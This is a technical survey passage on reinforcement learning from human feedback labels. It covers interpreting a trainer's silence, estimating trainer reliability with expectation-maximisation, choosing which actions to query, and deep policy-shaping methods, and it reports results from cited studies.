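The new part is that silence can also be evidence of whether an action was correct. Suppose C is 0.95, and the trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions they think are correct and 90% of those they think are incorrect. The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one, so silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 6. An explicit "wrong" would divide them by 19. If the trainer had the opposite habits, silence would multiply the odds by about 6. If the two rates of silence, μ₊ and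 μ₋, were equal, silence would have no effect.

A designer rarely knows a trainer's habits in advance, so the researchers also developed I-SABL, which infers them. It starts with a guess at the correct policy and calculates how well each combination of μ₊ and μ₋ would explain the trainer's responses. It uses these results to choose a better policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing. This works because explicit labels soon reveal the correct action in some situations. The agent can check whether silence in those situations usually followed correct or incorrect actions, and interpret silence the same way elsewhere.

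People tested both algorithms online by teaching a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat approached from one of 12 positions every two seconds, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run. The dog's choice didn't affect where the next rat appeared. The dog received no environment reward, so the trainer alone decided which direction was correct.

In the first study, SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as if it were numerical reward. SABL was set to assume that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal, so its advantage came from how it handled explicit labels, not from interpreting silence. For example, it counted only the last response to each move, which let people correct a slip, while the other two algorithms added up all the responses.

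The second study did test the interpretation of silence. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Nearly all the participants had trained dogs before, and dog trainers tend to praise good behaviour and ignore mistakes, so interpreting their silence could help a lot. The study was small, and only 26 of the 43 people who joined finished training at least one dog.

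A test with simulated trainers shows how much a wrong assumption can slow an agent down. The agent, on a 15-by-15 grid, had to work out which of 192 policies the trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps it took.

| Simulated trainer | SABL, ignoring silence | I-SABL | SABL, correct strategy | SABL, opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 46.7 | 44.4 | 46.7 | – |
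| Mostly praises | 152.8 | 68.7 | 65.0 | Usually failed |
| Mostly criticises | 190.9 | 76.2 | 51.3 | Usually failed |

I-SABL did almost as well when it had to infer the trainer's strategy as when it knew it, except with the trainer who mostly criticised. But these trainers were simulated and followed the algorithm's model of feedback exactly, which real people may not do.

SABL and I-SABL learn only from the trainer, so they can't detect that the trainer is wrong. An agent could use their probabilities as the feedback policy in Advise and combine them with what it has learned from environment reward, but Loftin and colleagues did not test this.

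### How people differ, and how often they are right

In the two dog-training studies, people mostly praised in 125 sessions, responded to both correct and incorrect actions in 93, mostly criticised in 6, and rarely responded at all in 3. The Pac-Man rule of treating silence as approval would have been wrong for more than half of these sessions.

However, the researchers had recruited dog trainers. Paid online workers gave balanced feedback in 86% of sessions and focused on praise in 11%. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference, and neither did having it cry out when punished.

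Some people change strategy as the learner improves. One participant began by rewarding every correct move, then rewarded correct moves only at random, so silence no longer implied that a move was wrong. This fits the view of MacGlashan and colleagues that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but SABL assumes that μ₊ and μ₋ stay fixed. In the first study, participants kept the same strategy in both halves of about 85% of sessions, so the assumption was usually reasonable over a short session.

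These studies also measured people's consistency, which the Pac-Man experiment did not. Explicit labels were correct about 91.5% of the time in the two volunteer studies and 96.6% in the first study with paid workers. Some errors came from pressing the wrong button or responding at the wrong moment. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) reports that children teaching a robot gave less accurate feedback, at 89% in a game about parts of the body and 74% in a grammar game.

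Cederborg and colleagues' choice of 0.7 therefore looks cautious for an easy task but reasonable for a harder one. At 0.7, a "right" label multiplies the odds by 2.3, while at 0.915 it would multiply them by nearly 11. Individual accuracy can also differ greatly from the average. In the grammar game, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points, so some children were probably little better than chance.

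### Criticising moves or giving directions

The Pac-Man volunteers judged recordings, so they never saw an agent respond to their feedback. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had 24 people each train two agents live to find an injured person in a maze and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. Each person trained one agent by criticising its moves and the other by telling it where to go, in random order. According to the 2018 version of the paper, none of the participants were experts in machine learning, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

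The first agent used Advise. People could praise or criticise it in their own words, such as "That's great" or "You're wasting time", and software classified each remark as positive or negative. The second agent accepted only the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It followed each command immediately and could keep going in the same direction for several steps. It also stored the command it had followed in each square and repeated that move on later visits unless the person gave a new command. Where it had no command to follow, it chose moves by Bayesian Q-learning, which was also the basis of the first agent.

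The agent that took directions earned significantly more reward than the other agent, finished in fewer steps and needed less training time. People also found it less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used what they said. They gave both agents about the same number of instructions.

This is good evidence that the second agent was better to work with, but not that directions are always better than criticism. The same number of instructions gave the two agents different amounts of information, because "left" picks out one move from four while "wrong" rules out only one, and a single direction could apply to several squares. The critical remarks were also interpreted by software trained on film reviews, which may have misclassified some of them. The experiment changed all these things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

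People talked about control more than efficiency when they explained their answers. In a separate analysis of those answers, Krening and Feigh found that people became frustrated when they felt powerless, when they couldn't understand the agent's choices, when giving instructions was complicated, or when the agent didn't act on an instruction immediately. Nobody mentioned reward or training time. An Advise agent is likely to cause some of this frustration, because a label only changes the probability of an action, so the agent may repeat a move right after a person has called it bad. Several of the Wargus users similarly complained that the agent's new policy seemed to ignore their critiques.

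An agent that obeys people may earn less reward, though. In one simulation, two instructions led the agent along the shortest route, which took 10 steps and earned 102 points. Four instructions led it on a detour away from the radiation, which took 12 steps and earned 100. A person who dislikes seeing the agent walk beside radiation may prefer the detour, and Krening and Feigh argue that the agent should respect that choice. But the agent would also follow a mistaken instruction, and no amount of environment reward would override it. A designer has to decide whether people are there to help the agent earn reward faster or to say how they want the task done.

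The simulations revealed another problem with oracles. When each instruction lasted five steps and the oracle gave advice only 20% of the time, the agent repeatedly walked into walls, and many episodes passed before the oracle corrected it. A person would have noticed and spoken up. Krening and Feigh point out that they might have rejected long-lasting instructions based on the simulated results alone, even though two well-chosen ones were enough to solve the maze.

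### Judging whether the feedback helped

People often can't tell whether an agent is learning at all, so they may not see that a correction has made it worse and that they should take it back or try another. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and quick responses made it seem to adapt, and people exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it. A robot may also learn continuously while its behaviour changes too little for the teacher to notice.

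*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested directly whether people could recognise a harmful update. It analysed results from 280 people who watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants knew how many points each ball and hazard was worth. They marked moves they disagreed with and named better ones. The system then proposed a new policy, and most participants could accept it or keep the old one. Each person did this five times, after a warning that updates could make the agent worse.

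The warning was justified. In a control group that received every update automatically, the new policy scored higher in 74% of cases on the board where the person had given feedback, but in only 65% when scores were averaged over 18 boards.

The other participants saw the old and new policies side by side. One group watched the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, and a third on a random board. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the original board chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

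The original board was misleading because an update can fix the mistakes a person just pointed out while causing new ones elsewhere. People still rated it highest for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they had understood the update.

Telling people what a robot has learned can also make them better teachers. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it examples. For instance, someone might try to teach it that all the shapes and colours must differ but choose an example with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot would learn only the rule about colours. People taught better when the system compared what they had meant to teach with what the robot had learned than when it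 reported only the robot's performance.

Neither study trained an agent by combining labels with reward. For each update, Solomon and colleagues' system chose one of six policies trained in advance, one that agreed best with the person's corrections. It also used the known scoring rule to find the most revealing board. If that rule covers everything that matters, the system can compare the old and new policies and reject a harmful update without asking anyone. A person's judgement is most useful when the reward leaves something out, but then the difference in reward may not reveal the most important change. The system could instead show situations where the old and new policies choose different actions, which it can find without knowing what the person values.

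## Feedback from several trainers of unknown reliability

Advise requires a value for each trainer's consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. Measuring C directly would require comparing the trainer's labels with the right answers, and a designer who had those answers would have little need for the trainer. Having several trainers makes C harder to determine, since one may be an expert, another may be guessing, and another may have confused the two buttons.

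In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the right answers and each person's error rate together. Their method starts from a guess at the answers and estimates each person's error rate by counting their mistakes against it. It then works out the likely answers again, giving more weight to reliable people, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the Dawid–Skene method as the foundation of many later methods for learning from crowds.

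### Checking trainers against the agent's own experience

*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez et al., 2019) applied this idea to Advise. Here the unknown answer is whether an action is optimal, and the agent also has some evidence about this from the environment reward.

Suppose a trainer has called an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times, so the label balance Δ is u − v. The agent starts with C at 0.5 and repeats two steps. It calculates the probability P that the action is optimal, using the reward policy π_R and the labels:

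P = π_R C^Δ / [π_R C^Δ + (1 − π_R)(1 − C)^Δ]

Then it re-estimates C as the share of labels that were probably correct:

C = [P u + (1 − P) v] / (u + v)

The "right" labels were correct if the action is optimal, and the "wrong" labels were correct if it isn't.

Suppose an agent at square A of the six-square game has learned to give moving to B a probability of 0.7. Ann has called this move "right" four times and "wrong" once, while Ben has called it "right" once and "wrong" four times.

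| Round | P (move to B is optimal) | Ann's C | Ben's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Settled | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the consistency C is 0.5, the labels have no effect, so the first round depends entirely on the reward policy. After that, each improvement in C makes the agent surer of the answer, which improves C further.

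The agent combines trainers by multiplying their evidence. Ann's labels multiply the odds in favour of B by 4³ = 64. Ben's C is 0.2, so each of his "wrong" labels is evidence for the move, and his labels also multiply the odds by 64. If the agent had assumed a C of 0.8 for both trainers, their labels would have cancelled out.

But these ten labels don't justify such confidence. They are equally consistent with an honest Ann and an inverted Ben, and with the reverse. A full Bayesian calculation that began with no opinion about either trainer would therefore leave the probability at 0.7. Expectation-maximisation turned the agent's mild preference into near certainty because it treated its estimates of C as exact. If the agent had mildly preferred the pit, with 0.3 for B, the same steps would have led it to treat Ben as the honest trainer and enter the pit just as confidently. With π_R at 0.5,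 both estimates of C would have stayed at 0.5.

The method is more reliable when it estimates C from many situations, so the agent makes an estimate for each state and action it experiences and keeps a running average for each trainer. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) weights each new estimate by the number of labels in that state multiplied by the sum of the absolute Q-values there. If all Q-values start at zero, states the agent knows nothing about have no influence on the average. This matters when there are four moves, because an untried move then starts with a probability of only 0.25, and three "right" labels for it would push that state's estimate of C towards zero.

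The weighting is crude because a state where every action is worth about 400 gets a large weight even if the agent can't tell which action is best. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the measure needs improvement and works only when Q-values start near zero.

The trainers in the 2019 experiment were two programs, one using infrared motion sensors and the other using depth cameras. They labelled the choices of an agent on a wristband that recognises its wearer's activities. Every five seconds, the agent chose between a few low-power measurements and a larger set that used more power. It received its reward only at the end of a 20-minute session. The agent learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and reached a higher reward.

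The estimated C of both trainers rose during training because the agent's policy came to agree with them, not because the sensors had improved. A low estimate early in training may therefore reflect the agent's policy more than the trainer's reliability.

### Telling an honest trainer from an inverted one

In 2021 tests on the small Pac-Man game, Yamagata and colleagues found that a simulated trainer with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8 when the agent estimated C, because reversing every label from a trainer with a C of 0.2 gives labels with a C of 0.8. An agent that wrongly assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer did much worse.

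They also tested eight trainers together, with values of C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The average is 0.55, so a label from a randomly chosen trainer is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The agent's estimates of C still approached the true values for all eight, and it learned faster than an agent without trainers or one that assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer. However, the simulated "adversarial" trainers made their errors at random. A real adversary could label honestly until the agent's estimate of their C was high and then lie at a critical moment, which an average over all situations would not reveal.

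The agent can use environment reward to detect an inverted trainer only after it has learned something from that reward. In Pac-Man this happens fairly soon. When reward is sparse, the reward policy stays flat for a long time, so the agent can't check its trainers when it needs their feedback most.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) relies on the majority instead. It replaces environment reward with the trainers' combined verdict and assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. The agent's trust in a trainer is (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), where α is the accumulated evidence for the trainer and β the evidence against, so trust in a new trainer starts at 0.5.

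While the agent knows little about its trainers, it mostly adds up their votes, weighted by trust. As it gathers evidence about them, it shifts towards multiplying probabilities, as Advise does. Suppose two new trainers call a move "right" and a third calls it "wrong". The agent gives "right" a probability of 2/3 and "wrong" a probability of 1/3. It counts the difference, 1/3, as evidence for each trainer in the majority and against the dissenter. Its trust in each majority trainer rises to 0.57, and its trust in the dissenter falls to 0.43.

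In simulations with 50 trainers answering 1,000 questions, this mixture was nearly always more accurate than voting or multiplication alone. Voting was slightly better when all the trainers had the same reliability and it was below about 0.75. The mixture rates trainers as more reliable when they agree with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. If two of the three trainers share a misunderstanding, the agent learns to treat the correct one as unreliable, and it has no reward it could use to detect the mistake.

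### Keeping track of uncertainty about the trainers

A designer can also start from the belief that most trainers are honest. In the 2025 paper on active query selection, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez gave the agent a probability distribution over each trainer's C and another over the best action in each state. They used variational inference, which approximates a complicated joint distribution with simpler ones and adjusts each in turn.

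The distribution over C is a beta distribution, which two numbers describe. They act like counts of correct and incorrect labels. The agent adds each trainer's labels to these counts in proportion to the current probability that each label was correct. It then updates its beliefs about the actions:

q(a) ∝ π_R(a) × e^(Σ g Δ(a))

The sum runs over the trainers. Each trainer's g is E[log C] − E[log(1 − C)], which is close to the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect labels. The reward policy is the prior, so the agent relies on its experience of reward where it has no labels, but enough labels can override that experience. The agent uses q directly as its policy.

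In the experiments, every trainer started with counts of 90 and 10, as if the agent had already seen 100 labels and found 90 correct. A new trainer's label therefore multiplies the odds by about 9. If Ann and Ben had started with these counts, their ten labels would have raised the probability of moving to B from 0.70 to only about 0.79, because the agent would have trusted both of them from the start.

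This prior lets the agent distinguish honest trainers from inverted ones even when the reward provides no information, but it makes the agent slow to notice a bad trainer. If a trainer's true C is 0.3, the estimate takes about 200 labels to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, even when the agent knows the right answers. Until then, the agent treats each of the trainer's labels as more likely right than wrong, although most of them are wrong.

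Erskine and colleagues tested the estimation on Pac-Man with one simulated trainer at a time, whose true consistency C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent that estimated C did well in all four cases, while an agent that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when that was wrong. The best result came from the agent that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 0.8. If a designer knows a trainer's consistency, the agent should use that value instead of estimating it from labels.

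### Choosing which actions to ask about

People have limited time, so the agent should ask about actions where a label would help most. After an episode, the agent in the 2025 system calculates how uncertain it is about each action it took and requests labels for the most uncertain ones.

For this, the agent needs the probability that one particular action is best, given both reward and labels. It first uses reward alone to estimate the probability that the action has the highest Q-value. Bayesian Q-learning does the same, but here the spread of each Q-value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. In the glucose test described below, the standard deviation was 71 after one visit and 7 after 100. The agent then combines this estimate with the evidence from labels by Bailer-Jones and Smith's rule, multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by the prior. Advise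 can skip the division when all actions start out equally likely, because it compares them only with each other. Here the agent has to divide because it compares one action with all the alternatives together. With four actions, the prior probability that a given one is best is 0.25, and the probability that it isn't is 0.75. Before any evidence arrives, multiplying without dividing gives 0.25² against 0.75², or a probability of 0.1, which is lower than the prior. Dividing by 0.25 and 0.75 restores the correct value of 0.25. If each source separately raised the probability to 0.5, the combined probability would be 0.75.

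The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no question it peaks at one bit when the probability is 0.5. But an agent that has learned nothing about four actions gives each a probability of 0.25, and Erskine and colleagues wanted the measure to peak there. Their one-vs-all entropy first rescales the probability p for N actions:

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)]

It then takes the Shannon entropy of p′, which compares the action with the average alternative instead of with all the alternatives together. With four actions, p = 0.25 gives p′ = 0.5 and an entropy of one bit, and p = 0.7 gives p′ = 0.875 and an entropy of 0.54 bits.

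| Probability that the action is best | Shannon entropy | One-vs-all entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The two measures would lead the agent to ask different questions. Shannon entropy ranks an action with a 0.7 probability of being best above one with a 0.25 probability, and one-vs-all entropy reverses the order. The paper claims that its method gets the most information from each label, but Shannon entropy is exactly the information that a perfectly reliable answer to "is this the best action?" would provide. One-vs-all entropy favours actions about which the agent has no opinion. This may help exploration, but the experiments compared one-vs-all entropy only with random selection and with no feedback.

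### From Pac-Man to blood glucose

In the games, four simulated trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 judged the agent's actions against a previously trained policy. Erskine and colleagues also tested the method on simulated people with type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses based on glucose readings, meals, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for some preclinical trials. This test used five trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and an existing insulin-control program supplied the right answers.

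The table gives the area under the learning curve for the games, where a higher number means faster learning. For the simulated patients, it gives the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Test | No feedback | Random queries | Selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
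| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Selection made almost no difference in Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers, or on the easy Frozen Lake map, and little difference on the open map. It helped most on the hard map, a maze in which every successful route passes through a few narrow gaps. The researchers suggest that when many routes succeed, the agent stays uncertain because several actions are equally good, and asking which is best wastes a label. They also suspect that some decisions score as difficult on the measure early in training only because the agent lacks experience.

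For the simulated patients, selection raised the time in range by 5 to 8 percentage points over random queries, but over 70% of the total gain in each case came from having feedback at all. The time-in-range figures cover all 2,000 training episodes, including the early ones when the agent dosed badly, so they measure how quickly it learned and not how well the final policy worked. The test used only three of the simulator's 30 virtual patients, with five training runs for each.

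An agent can also decide when to ask for help by tracking its own progress. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) tested this in a simulated task where a robot arm picked up a cube. The agent asked only if its performance had worsened or stopped improving, then waited for a set period before asking again. It succeeded every time, compared with 61% of the time without help, and used about half as many queries as an agent that always asked.

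But random querying also succeeded every time, and it used slightly less of the query budget, 12.6% against 13.2%. The authors attribute this to the task being simple, with help useful at almost any moment. Their results support asking less often but don't show that waiting for progress to stall is better than asking at random.

Guo and colleagues studied when an agent should ask again about an action that trainers have already judged. Their agent stores each verdict and repeats the question with a probability of one minus its confidence. In a grid world with five simulated trainers, an agent that never asked again often got stuck in loops because an early verdict was wrong. An agent that asked after every action needed about ten times as many answers, yet at most levels of trainer reliability it learned a worse policy than the agent that asked again selectively.

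### Advice that comes with its own uncertainty

A single value of C describes a trainer's average reliability, but people are often surer of some pieces of advice than others. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) attached an uncertainty to each piece of advice using subjective logic, in which an opinion divides a total weight of 1 among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. This distinguishes an adviser who knows the chances are even from one who has no idea, whereas a probability of 0.5 would describe both. Guo and colleagues used the same logic to describe the agent's trust in a trainer, while Dagenais and David used it to describe the adviser's opinion of the environment.

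In the Frozen Lake game, an adviser rates a square from −2 to +2. A rating of −2 puts all the weight that isn't uncertainty into disbelief, and +2 puts it into belief. The agent then combines the opinion with its current probability p for each move that leads to the square. The published formula has several parts, but for a policy expressed as ordinary probabilities it simplifies to

new odds = p/(1 − p) × (1 − d)/(1 − b)

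Suppose an adviser rates a hole −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, so that d is 0.5 and b is 0. The odds of moving into the hole fall by half, from 1/3 to 1/6, and the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.143. Rescaling the probabilities of all four moves so that they add up to 1 raises it to 0.16.

Apart from this rescaling, the effect is the same as one "wrong" label in Advise from a trainer with C = 2/3. More generally, a −2 rating with uncertainty u acts like a "wrong" label with C = 1/(1 + u). At u = 0.8, C is 0.56 and the rating hardly affects the agent. At u = 0, C is 1 and the probability of the move drops to zero, so an adviser who is certain but mistaken can permanently prevent the agent from taking a good route.

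The researchers either set each adviser's uncertainty or calculated it from the distance between the adviser's position and the square, because they expected people to find it difficult to state it themselves. In Dagenais and David's 2025 tests on a 12-by-12 map, an unadvised agent collected an average total reward of 698 over 10,000 episodes. An agent that received a person's advice about 10% of the squares collected 9,768 when the uncertainty was 0, 6,121 when it was 0.4 and 1,126 when it was 0.8. The improvement was not statistically significant at 0.6 and above.

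We can learn little from these results about unreliable advice. The adviser was one of the authors and could see the whole map, and the experimenters raised the stated uncertainty without making the advice less accurate. The test therefore shows that good advice helps less when the agent gives it less weight. To show that stated uncertainty is useful, the experimenters would need advisers who make mistakes and are less certain when they do.

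The 2024 experiments came closer to this by using two people with partial knowledge, who each advised on 10% of the squares. When one was at the start and the other at the goal, the agent collected 7,552, compared with 607 without advice. It collected only 4,925 when they were in the other two corners. One likely reason is that an adviser at the goal has no uncertainty about it, while advisers in the other two corners are each halfway across the map from it and have an uncertainty of 0.5.

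An adviser's confidence is useful only if it corresponds to accuracy, which is a concern with artificial advisers too. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies policy shaping to guidance from a language model and cites work reporting that such models are overconfident. An agent could check an adviser's stated confidence against reward, as the expectation-maximisation methods do with labels.

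### The right judgement at the wrong moment

Both C and subjective logic assume that a judgement refers to a definite action or state. In a fast task, a person may correctly see that something is going wrong but respond at an inconsistent time. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this by having each of two operators watch 100 videos of robots failing, five times per video, and mark when they would have taken control. More than half of the intervention times differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

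If the agent assumes that the action just before an intervention was the mistake, such delays will make it blame different actions for the same failure. Zhang and colleagues' agent gives a small penalty to the step before an intervention, but it learns the whole range of returns that may follow an action instead of just the average. When it explores, it compares several actions by the lower part of their ranges and takes the one whose bad outcomes are least bad. An action that sometimes leads to an intervention and sometimes to success can therefore look risky even if its average return is good. The agent does not estimate each operator's reliability or reaction time, and it does not need to work out which interventions came late.

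## Neural networks that extend feedback to states nobody labelled

Advise keeps a separate label balance for every action in every state. This works in a small Pac-Man game, where the agent returns to the same positions repeatedly. But a robot arm described by its joint angles and speeds, or an agent that sees camera images, almost never returns to exactly the same state. Nearly every label balance is then zero, so the formula gives each action a probability of 0.5, even if a trainer has labelled a hundred very similar positions.

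A neural network can extend feedback to unlabelled states by learning to predict from a description of the state whether each action is good there. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so each label, right or wrong, also changes the predictions for neighbouring states. Predictions far from any labelled state are little more than guesses. *CueLearner* (2025), which trains a network on feedback about a base policy's actions, notes that this feedback covers only the situations that policy produces. One of its remedies is to collect new feedback on the corrected behaviour and retrain the network.

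### The truth as a hidden variable

*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends Advise with a method called Deep Policy Shaping (DPS). Its network takes in the state and estimates, for each action, the probability y that the action is optimal. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so several actions can be good in the same state, as in the version of Advise that Cederborg and colleagues used.

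The network never sees whether an action really was optimal. It sees only labels, which are correct with probability C, the trainer's consistency. DPS therefore treats the truth as a hidden variable. A trainer says "right" either because the action is optimal and the label is correct, or because the action is not optimal and the label is a mistake:

P("right") = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of its probability.

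Suppose C is 0.8 and the network assigns a 99% probability to an action being bad, but the trainer calls it "right". The formula gives this label a probability of 0.206, for a loss of 1.58. Treating every label as true would give a loss of 4.61. With C at 0.8 the loss can never exceed 1.61, so an occasional mistake can't easily undo what the network has learned from many other labels.

Wei and colleagues say their model matches Advise when states can be counted, but the two can give different answers even though they share the same assumption about how labels go wrong. After one "right" label at C = 0.8, Advise gives the action a probability of 0.8, while the network's loss is lowest at y = 1. After six "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, Advise gives 0.996, and a network fitted to those eight labels alone would settle at 0.92. Advise treats whether the action is good as a fixed fact and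 combines all the labels as evidence about it. The network instead estimates how often the action is good in states like this one, so it can become too confident after very few labels.

DPS protects against this in two ways. It trains several sets of outputs on one shared base, because such ensembles represent uncertainty better than a single network. It also limits every output to between 0.5 − β and 0.5 + β, where β starts at 0.5 and shrinks at every step. Once β has fallen to 0.25, the labels can make one action at most three times as likely as another. This shrinking range reintroduces a fading schedule, which Advise did not need, and a designer has to choose its speed.

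The agent multiplies these outputs by its reward policy, as Advise does. The reward policy comes from a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. A DQN is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best actions from experience gathered under another policy. The labels can therefore influence which actions the agent tries without distorting its Q-values. Boltzmann selection starts at a temperature of 100, which makes the reward policy almost uniform, so the labels determine most of the agent's early preferences.

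### A simulated arm with good and bad settings

Wei and colleagues tested DPS on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to touch a target. The agent could turn either joint in either direction or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for every step spent very close to the target. The trainer was an oracle built from a previously trained DQN. It labelled an action "right" if the action's Q-value was within 2.5% of the best, so several actions could be "right" in one state. The experimenters reversed a set proportion of the labels at random, and the feedback stopped after 10,000 steps, or 200 episodes.

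They compared DPS with a plain DQN and with DQN-TAMER, an earlier method described below. The table shows how much each method increased the area under the learning curve compared with the DQN. The first two columns of results use the best of ten randomly chosen settings for learning rate, regularisation and fading. The last two average over 100 random settings.

| Correct labels | DPS, best setting | DQN-TAMER, best setting | DPS, average setting | DQN-TAMER, average setting |
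|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

The averages are more useful to a designer, who can't ask a person to repeat the training ten times to find the best settings. On average, DPS was significantly better than the DQN only when every label was correct. When 60% were correct, DPS was not significantly different from the DQN, and DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than the DQN.

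The tuned results are less reliable. Choosing the best of ten settings favours both methods over the DQN, whose settings were not tuned. DQN-TAMER also did better with 60% correct labels than with 75%, which suggests that chance can produce differences of about ten percentage points.

The experimenters also told DPS the exact proportion of correct labels, which nobody would know for a real trainer. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021), a short version of the work, leaves the effect of getting this proportion wrong to future research.

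### Adding approval to a deep Q-network

DQN-TAMER is the action biasing of Knox and Stone with neural networks. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained one network, Q, on environment reward and another, H, on feedback of +1 or −1. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

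H minimises the squared error of its predictions, so it learns the average label. For an optimal action this is 2C − 1, where C is the trainer's consistency, which gives 0.6 when C is 0.8 and 0.2 when C is 0.6. Less reliable trainers therefore have less influence once H has been trained on enough labels, even though the method has no setting for consistency. The designer still has to choose the weights, as in ordinary action biasing.

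Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER in a maze and a taxi game. A simulated trainer approved of moves that brought the agent closer to its goal. In the maze tests, adding the feedback to the reward helped a DQN when feedback was immediate, but a delay of up to two steps removed the advantage. An agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving when feedback ended after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER handled both problems and performed best overall.

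The researchers also trained a small robot car to get through a maze, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. Software scored a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The car learned even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but this was a demonstration without a comparison.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) questions whether a trainer that measures distance to the goal represents real people, whose feedback tends towards praise and depends on the agent's current behaviour. The same doubt applies to the oracle that trained DPS.

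### Judgements that depend on the learner's skill

Advise, DPS and DQN-TAMER all store labels as lasting evidence about an action. If people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does, a stored label goes out of date as the learner improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having people recruited online train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing a patch of green squares. The dog followed a script for three episodes. In the first two, it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the trainer's group. In the third, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third episode.

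People whose dog had been bad gave that same step an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had already been taking the detour gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The first group differed significantly from the other two, so people can praise or criticize the same action depending on what came before it.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the action's advantage over the agent's current policy:

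A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return if the agent takes an action and then follows its current policy, and V is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 0.5 and 1. A beginner that chooses them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time has a V of 0.15, while a skilled agent that chooses them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time has a V of 0.85.

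| Action | Return | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage for the skilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| Middle | 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Best | 1 | +0.85 | +0.15 |

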